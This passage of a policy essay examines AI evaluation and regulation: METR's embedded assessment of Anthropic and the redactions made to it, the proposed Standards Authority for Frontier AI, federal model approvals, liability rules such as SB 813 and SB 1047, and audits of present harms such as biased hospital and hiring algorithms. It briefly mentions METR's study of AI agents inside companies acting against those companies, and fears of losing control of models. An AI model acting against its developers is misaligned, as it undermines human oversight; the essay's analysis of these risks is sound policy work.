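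The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is much harder to check. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know that important evidence is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR was unsure what much of it meant.

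Anthropic's reason for the redactions makes it especially hard for an outsider to tell whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more. Information that would help a competitor build powerful AI faster may be dangerous to publish, but it is also valuable to Anthropic as a trade secret.

Redactions caused less trouble in an earlier pilot. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no redactions were important to its conclusions except where noted.

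The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. SE Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

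METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its November review, which is some evidence against the charge that METR cannot be independent. But the disagreement was mild and concerned models that both considered low-risk. A finding that threatened a major release would be a much harder test of whether Anthropic would let METR keep its access.

OpenAI made similar arrangements in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the model went on sale before the public saw the finding.

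Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, so in two years it could exceed the $336 million that, by one estimate, Coefficient has given to AI safety since 2017. Developers could then become a larger source of evaluation funding than investor-donors, and the main conflict of interest would be evaluators' dependence on the companies they test.

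METR called its spring exercise a pilot, and its staff have tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the companies and would tell the public about anything alarming. They have also said that companies' willingness to share information limits their work more than METR's capacity does. On that view, voluntary access is a stopgap, because hiring more evaluators would not remove the limit but a legal duty to give them access could.

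In a policy statement on third-party testing, Anthropic also called tests under its own voluntary framework insufficient because they rely on decisions by a single private company, and said that every frontier developer should face testing. Amodei has since called for mandatory outside tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his plan, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

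This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic supports voluntary testing to avoid legislation. It makes it more plausible that the tests would exclude rivals, who would have to pass them too. But an agency with that power could also stop Anthropic's own models.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed the idea in July, calling for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

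Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December they had not announced a launch.

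The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, the new authority would have no public supervisor and no obvious way to make rivals join.

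李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's article, reports that the draft order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This complicates the shielding claim because, although industry self-regulation replaced public oversight, the companies proposing it had first asked for public oversight, which two other large companies helped block.

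According to the same summary, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

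Meta and many open-weight developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations. They could still face the standards later if their models reached a capability threshold that the authority would set. Three incumbents could therefore help decide when a competitor needs testing and what the test should be. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

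The authority's power to accredit auditors could matter more than its tests. Auditors may be scarce when Illinois starts to require outside audits in 2028. If state officials or customers came to trust only auditors with the authority's approval, the three companies would influence who could audit their rivals, and the voluntary scheme would become a barrier to entry.

Gadinis uses accounting to show how an industry body can become more independent. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, which he says operated as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new structure separated the standard-setters from the industry that paid for them, with full-time members who gave up their positions at firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require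 the standards.

The SEC had leverage because the committee wanted its recognition. An AI standards authority would face similar pressure if states or federal agencies refused to accept its accreditations until outsiders controlled the appointments. Without such a demand, its founders would have little reason to give up control.

### The federal framework and Anthropic's withdrawn models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial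 release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. A company that has seen officials force a competitor's best models off the market has good reason to seek approval first, whatever the order says. The arrangement also lacks some of the usual safeguards of licensing. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and can usually appeal a refusal, but Techdirt, citing Axios, notes that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating models.

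The government's intervention in this episode hurt an incumbent, which at first sight counts against the critics. The models were unavailable for 19 days. In that time, the hypothetical model that earns $300 million a year would lose about $16 million in revenue, or about three times the price of the $5 million test. But some customers may have moved to OpenAI or Google, which would have shifted business between incumbents without helping smaller companies.

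The intervention may also have had more to do with Anthropic's relations with the administration than with testing policy. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the government's approach "haphazard at best". They argued that the Pentagon's earlier actions against Anthropic violated the First Amendment because officials wanted to punish the company. If officials can treat companies differently depending on how well they get along with them, a regime can harm one incumbent and still favour others.

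Secrecy probably also favours large companies over small ones. The White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading AI companies to an overview of the framework. A challenger that wasn't invited would have to guess what officials wanted. If it had only one model to sell, a similar order could stop most of its income. So a system that cost Anthropic 19 days of sales could still entrench the largest companies as a group.

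However, any investor-donor who held Anthropic shares that June had a financial reason to oppose a system in which officials could force a single company's models off the market without publishing their criteria.

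## Testing and legal liability

Liability gives developers a reason to take care, because courts can make them pay for harm their models cause, without requiring officials to decide beforehand which models to allow. Legislators have combined liability with testing in several ways, some of which would protect incumbents from lawsuits and some of which would expose them. Critics who say that investor-donors promote testing at the expense of liability, however, tend to treat the two as alternatives.

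### What a lawsuit could cost a developer

An injured person would usually sue a developer for negligence and would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the injured person would still have to prove causation but not carelessness, so even a careful developer would have to pay.

Plaintiffs may find their case hard to prove because the developer holds the training records and test results that might show carelessness. If a criminal used the model, the developer can also blame the criminal. Under California's AB 316 (text published by CalMatters), a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame.

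Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance prevents $5 million of expected harm and is worth buying at $4 million. Under strict liability, the developer buys it because its own expected damages fall by $5 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer also buys it, provided it expects a court to find it careless for not doing so. Having bought the safeguard, the developer owes nothing for the remaining risk under negligence, but would still expect to pay $5 million a year under strict liability.

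Real developers don't know these numbers. A company can't budget for a verdict that might be nothing or $10 billion the way it can for a $5 million test. It could sensibly pay for the test even if it cost more than the expected damages, particularly if a good result kept the company out of court.

### When liability fails

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. Lawsuits work better where companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does. They can also cost less to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Safety rules work better where the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or where victims may never sue because the harm affects many people slightly, appears years later or is hard to trace.

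If the developer in the example has only $1 billion, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected damages are $1 million a year, although the expected harm is still $10 million. The $4 million safeguard would save the developer only $500,000, so the developer would not buy it. If victims could trace the harm to the right developer only half the time, the saving would fall to $250,000. A rule requiring the safeguard would solve both problems, as long as the regulator knew which safeguard to require.

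An engineered pandemic would meet both of Shavell's conditions for regulation. The damage could bankrupt even the largest developer, and investigators might never learn which model its makers had used. A donor who worries mainly about such disasters therefore has a good reason to prefer testing unconnected to shares. That reason is much weaker for ordinary harms. If a medical chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice, the developer can afford the damages and probably knows better than a regulator how to prevent the mistake.

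Shavell favoured using both safety regulation and liability for many risks. He argued that obeying a safety rule should not excuse a company from liability, since companies would then do no more than the rule required, even where their activities were unusually dangerous. He also argued that breaking a rule should not always prove negligence, because a company might pose less risk than the regulator had assumed.

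### What a test result means in court

A legislature can treat a passed test as a defence, treat a failed or skipped test as evidence of negligence, or leave liability law as it is.

A complete defence is worth most to rich companies. Suppose a $5 million certificate blocked every claim in the example. A developer able to pay the full $10 billion would avoid expected damages of $10 million a year, for a net gain of $5 million. The developer with $1 billion would avoid only $1 million in expected damages, for a net loss of $4 million. The defence would therefore favour incumbents even if every developer could get the certificate at the same price.

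A developer may prefer not to test its model, because if it finds a danger and releases the model anyway, claimants can find the record of that test. Letting courts treat a missing test as carelessness would remove this reason to avoid testing. It would expose incumbents to more lawsuits, but it would also expose small firms that could not afford the test.

California's legislators considered and rejected the strongest form of defence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that developers who opted in to oversight by competing, government-authorised private bodies should get protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. The first version of that bill went further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*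 (2025), certification would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee expected certified developers to do only the minimum, and it expected companies using their products to avoid looking for dangers. It also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

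Supporters such as the free-market Reason Foundation, in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, argued that the scheme would give developers predictability and reward early action. But technology trade groups opposed the bill, as did consumer lawyers. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected to its vague criteria or to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Their opposition counts against the idea that incumbents' lobbyists wrote the bill's immunity provision, though companies may still want immunity.

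After the hearing in April 2025, the bill's author replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken due care until someone produced contrary evidence. That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said the next version would change the type of legal protection again, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. Legislators then dropped the presumption, as the successive drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

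The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit of the developer "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The developer can cite the audit as a sign of care, and the claimant can answer with evidence of carelessness. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself create liability. These rules are close to what Shavell recommended and fall well short of the immunity that Fathom first sought.

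Connecticut's HB 5222 gives developers slightly more legal protection. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a company can use its verification as evidence when a private person sues over injury or property damage, but only for risks the verification covers. It cannot use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031.

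Fathom called this evidentiary support a "meaningful market incentive" for companies to take part. But CBIA, the state's main business lobby, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that a very similar pilot in an earlier bill did not provide "a true legal safe harbor". CBIA was right about the legal effect, since a jury can disregard the evidence. A certificate might still impress a jury, however, and the Connecticut act has no matching clause that counts a missing certificate against a developer.

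The draft Great American AI Act would instead protect independent verification organizations from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to Trahan's office. Kalkar and colleagues note an exception for wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because an evaluator with a few million dollars could not pay a $10 billion claim and might refuse the work. But with this immunity, a careless auditor would risk little more than losing its licence.

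Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects that auditors paid by developers will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under Illinois's law, he argues, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit discourages developers from hiring an auditor who will approve anything. The federal draft would preserve that prospect because it gives developers no immunity. It would also let the Commerce Department set rules for auditors, which Bullock considers a major improvement on Illinois's law.

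The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years but expressly exempts common law remedies. An ordinary negligence claim would therefore survive, but a new state statute making developers strictly liable for training dangerous models might not. Bullock warns that no existing preemption law uses the draft's key phrase, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. He opposes the draft as written because of the preemption clause.

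| Provision | Effect on a lawsuit | Role of the test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, first version (2025) | Blocks injury and property claims unless misconduct was intentional | Complete defence |
| SB 813, amended version (2025) | Court presumes due care until shown otherwise | Partial defence |
| SB 813, as enacted (2026) | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Evidence |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (2026) | Verification is admissible in some private claims | Evidence for the developer |
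| Great American AI Act (draft) | Auditor is immune; developer remains liable | No defence for the developer |

### The fight over SB 1047

California had already tried to combine mandatory testing with a legal duty of care. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, ended up covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026.

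SB 1047 would have given injured people no new right to sue, although opponents often called it a liability bill. The attorney general would have enforced it. Penalties for the most serious violations could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing, and 30 per cent for repeat violations. Victims could still have brought ordinary negligence claims, and the audits and published safety plans would have given them more evidence.

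In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted to restrict pre-harm enforcement to a few cases, such as a missing safety plan, false statements about the plan or an imminent catastrophe. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. If a catastrophe happened, it wanted courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

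Wiener accepted much of this in August. The amended bill dropped the agency and confined most penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. It also made a developer's safety plan and risk assessment relevant, but not conclusive, in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. California later took the same approach in SB 813.

Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to rely more on liability and less on rules enforced in advance, which does not fit the claim that incumbents want testing in place of liability. The request still suited a developer. By Shavell's reasoning, liability after the event is weakest for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, since no company could pay the damages for mass casualties. The amendments would have let developers write their own safety plans and prevented the state from using much of its power until after harm had occurred.

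The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group concerned with catastrophic risk, co-sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

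The Judiciary Committee later wrote that California's SB 1047 would have set a floor for AI governance, while the first version of SB 813 set a ceiling, because a certified developer had no reason to do more. In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's published safety frameworks but left out its general duty of reasonable care and its audits. Large developers were better off under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047, which supports the shielding argument. However, the companies and venture investors that fought SB 1047 are a more likely cause of that outcome than the AI safety donors, whose grantees supported it.

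### Whether AI investors' donations avoid liability

Open Philanthropy gave about $5.2 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, the charity linked to SB 1047's co-sponsor. Moskovitz and Tuna still held their Anthropic shares while the legislature considered the bill. The grant predates the bill and does not show that the couple asked for the legislation. But if they wanted their grantees to spare Anthropic from liability, this grant did not serve that aim, because a group linked to the charity later co-sponsored the bill.

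The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, is another counterexample. Its *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) recommended both mandatory outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI. But the institute's largest known gift came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, so its position is better evidence about Tallinn's associates than about how he spends his own money.

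Fathom fits the critics' account better because it sponsored SB 813, a bill that would have given certified companies near-total immunity. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no money from corporations, including frontier developers. That rules out direct payment by the companies the bill would have protected, but not donations from people who own shares in them. Its funding statement does not name the donors, so readers cannot tell from it whether any of them owned such shares.

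Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the most detailed case for liability as protection against AI catastrophes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that negligence claims would often fail because a claimant would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and nobody may yet know what that precaution is. He proposes that courts treat the training and release of dangerous systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

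He also has an answer to the problem of harms too large for any company to pay. Courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, or $100 million in expected harm that no court could collect afterwards. If the same release also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident of a related kind, a court could charge the developer $1 billion when the minor accident happens:

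extra damages = expected uncollectable harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident

The developer would then expect to pay $100 million before any catastrophe occurred. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so this approach would require a change in the law. The approach also depends on a reliable estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and it works badly for a disaster that gives no warning. Dangerous-capability tests are one of the few sources of evidence for such estimates, so a serious liability regime might need more testing.

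Weil's work shows that people worried about AI catastrophe have considered liability. It does not show how much donors have spent on it, and the available estimates of AI safety funding do not separate liability research from other policy work. The claim that investor-donors avoid liability altogether is wrong on this evidence, though they may still spend far more on testing.

### Who could afford to be liable

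Without compulsory insurance, liability can favour a small developer in one respect, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. That limit also makes the small developer more dangerous. The developer with $1 billion expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm it risked, while a rich incumbent expected to pay for all of it.

Weil would correct this by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous systems. Suppose every developer needed $10 billion of cover against the risk in the example. An insurer would expect to pay out $10 million a year and might charge $15 million to allow for its costs and profit. That premium is 2.5 per cent of revenue for a challenger with sales of $600 million, but 0.075 per cent for an incumbent with $20 billion. If the law let a company with enough assets insure itself, the incumbent could also avoid the insurer's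 $5 million margin.

The insurance would cost the challenger three times as much as the $5 million audit in the earlier example. A critic who prefers liability because testing entrenches incumbents would have to explain why the insurance would entrench them less. One possible answer is that premiums could reflect actual risk, so a small developer with a harmless model would pay very little for insurance but might pay as much as any other developer for an audit.

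Large damages awards have a similar effect. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and a year later it had a record stock market listing. Copyright cases follow different rules from physical injury cases, but the same bill would equal two and a half years of the challenger's revenue. This difference might also influence customers, since a hospital choosing between two equally safe models has reason to buy from the developer that could pay if something went wrong.

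Compulsory insurance would probably bring testing back anyway, because insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from and could require test results instead.

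## Testing and audits of present harms

Lawsuits do little for people who never learn that an AI system has harmed them. A patient usually cannot tell that an algorithm ranked her below someone less ill, but an auditor can find this out by comparing thousands of medical records. Critics of investor-donors fear that the money and attention going to capability tests leave too little for such audits.

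### An audit of a hospital algorithm

One of the best-known audits is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. They examined a commercial tool that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The tool gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th.

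The auditors obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015, then compared patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

Next they looked for the cause. The tool, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

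The auditors took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

A dangerous-capability test would have missed this harm, because the tool had none of the capabilities that such tests measure. The harm came from the manufacturer's choice of what to predict, and it could be found only in the hospital's records. Those records would not have helped anyone find out whether a model could plan a cyberattack.

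| | Dangerous-capability test | Present-harms audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, and sometimes its safeguards | A product as one or more organisations use it |
| Data | Tasks that testers write for the purpose | Records of real decisions and their results |
| Timing | Often before release | After the product has affected enough people to compare |
| People consulted | Biologists, security specialists, AI researchers | Experts in the field of use, and sometimes the people affected |

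Audits do not always involve the people affected. Obermeyer and colleagues worked from records and did not need to interview patients. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to involve affected people, and cite a proposal for accessibility testing in which people with disabilities would join the test teams and try AI tools at home and at work.

Consulting people does not give them control either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no published record of Kenya running a model itself. The exercise also shows that the two fields overlap, since a government network that tests frontier models was testing for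 fraud, which already harms people.

### Who has to arrange and pay for an audit

Audit laws often make the company that uses an AI product responsible for the audit. New York City's bias audit law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and racial group, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination.

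Suppose the small firm that ranks job applicants, with $8 million in annual revenue, has 100 employers as customers and an audit costs $40,000. If each employer commissioned its own audit, together they would pay $4 million, half the firm's annual revenue. If the firm arranged one audit for all of them, it would pay 0.5 per cent of its revenue. New York's rules allow employers to share an audit, as long as each one contributes its own data or has never used the tool before.

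The frontier AI laws require almost nothing of this firm. Replacing capability testing with present-harms audits would therefore move costs from incumbents to small sellers and ordinary employers. This seriously weakens the argument of critics who prefer audits on the ground that testing excludes small rivals. Their claim about shielding is stronger, because a developer whose model caused the bias may escape scrutiny if the law holds only the customer responsible for a biased product.

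The customer may also be unable to supply what the auditor needs. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide complete, credible data on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share such information with evaluators of deployed systems, which would shift part of the burden back to the companies best able to bear it.

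Compulsory audits can also be as undemanding as a voluntary framework. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers after New York's law took effect and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered.

### Whether lawmakers act only once

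Critics say that dangerous-capability testing displaces work on present harms by using up lawmakers' attention, drawing grants away, and changing what the law means by "safety". Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described a sense in Congress that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention" in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. On this view, passing a law on catastrophic risk could keep Congress from passing one on bias or privacy, even if no member opposed the second law.

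A spokesman for RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. That may be true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators, who have far less time for the subject.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

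These results are good evidence that alarming headlines do not crowd out other worries, at least in the short term, but they cannot show what years of such coverage would do. They also provide little evidence about how Congress sets priorities. A survey participant can call both problems serious, whereas a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose. Legislators might pass a law on only one of the two subjects even if the public is equally concerned about both.

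Congress's record does not fit the "one shot" argument neatly. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress therefore passed a law on a present harm first, while the FRONTIER Act, with its tests for catastrophic risk, was still in committee in September 2026. The 2025 law is narrow, however, and does not require anyone to audit AI systems for discrimination.

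Congress seems to have little time to pass a broader law. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that her sources thought only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were still writing it that September. If those sources were right, anything left out of that bill would have to wait until at least 2027.

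But recent events are a more obvious reason than donors for Congress's focus on extreme risks. Gold wrote that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning had jolted some lawmakers. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, linked the new proposals to recent cyber incidents and the fear that developers could lose control of their models. Events like these would have drawn attention without any grants. Donors' money could still have affected the outcome, because legislators in a crisis tend to use the experts and draft bills that are already available. Open Philanthropy had been paying for AI policy experts in Washington for years.

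### Two pools of money

In 2023 Deborah Raji told the same Politico reporter that groups working on present harms could not match the money and organisation behind catastrophic-risk work. Funders with a broader interest in AI's effects on society have since announced much larger sums. That November, ten foundations committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. In October 2025 another group of ten, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years.

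Humanity AI has pledged an average of $100 million a year, more than the main AI safety donors have been giving. Coefficient has given an estimated $336 million since 2017, or roughly $35 million a year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given $150 million since 2019, or about $20 million a year.

The comparison overstates Humanity AI's relative funding, though. Its money is also meant for education, the arts, democracy and work, so audits may receive only a small part of it. The total counts pledges rather than grants, and some foundations may be including money they would have spent anyway. Coefficient's annual average is also out of date. Its recent grants to Redwood and Epoch alone exceeded that average, at about $59 million. But not all of Coefficient's AI money pays for evaluations either. Without separate figures for evaluations and audits, nobody can say with confidence which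 gets more.

Technology fortunes support both fields. Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay, and the Kapor Foundation's founders made theirs in software. Mozilla, also a member of Humanity AI, gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Some of the money for work on AI's present harms therefore also depends on a frontier developer, but through a search contract rather than shares. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also supports METR, so at least one donor has not treated the two fields as rivals.

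Even a large gap would not prove displacement, because a grant for capability testing displaces an audit only if the donor would otherwise have paid for the audit, or if testing organisations use up something that audits need. Coefficient already gives heavily to global health, so if it stopped funding AI safety, the money might well go to malaria prevention. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy also said the organisation funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophic risks.

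Competition for staff is a more plausible route. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators and that many of them come from the same circles as frontier companies' staff. An organization with a generous grant for capability tests could hire a statistician away from a group that audits hiring tools, but hiring a virologist would not weaken that group, which would have had little use for one.

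Future donations could change the balance much more than past ones. Over five years, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least twice as much in evaluation as Humanity AI has pledged in total. If most of that money went to tests of frontier models, funding for audits of present harms could fall far behind even as it grew.

### What the law means by "safety"

The third claim is that legislators have begun to treat AI safety as only the prevention of catastrophes. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act has a broad title, but its auditors review developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. An employer might reasonably but wrongly assume that a model is safe to use for hiring because its developer had a clean audit under that law.

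In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That decision narrowed the institute's remit more directly than any donor could have. The new name is also more accurate, which is better for the public than calling something a safety test when it covers only a few kinds of danger.

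In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues made the same complaint about independent verification organizations. They argue that legislators are designing these bodies around frontier companies and catastrophic risks, so evaluators will become good at answering developers' questions but poor at helping a school or a hospital decide whether to use a product. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how a product performs with their own staff and customers, which they cannot learn from a test of the underlying model.

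Of the eight American laws and proposals that Kalkar and colleagues list, only Illinois's law, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophic risk. But these three are also the only ones that require developers to undergo an outside check. Connecticut and California make the check voluntary. A bill in Ohio would let each verifier choose which risks to assess, Virginia has only ordered a study, and a second California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The criticism is therefore accurate for compulsory verification and overstated for the rest. The list leaves out laws such as New York City's, which require audits of present harms without using verification organizations.

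These critics also have an interest in the outcome. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and also work for Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights. Two of them organise a university programme that tests AI in everyday use. Laws requiring evaluation wherever organisations use AI would create demand for that kind of work from thousands of customers instead of a few frontier developers. Their argument, like a donor's argument for capability testing, deserves to be judged on its evidence, with the interest kept in mind.

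### Anthropic's draft bill

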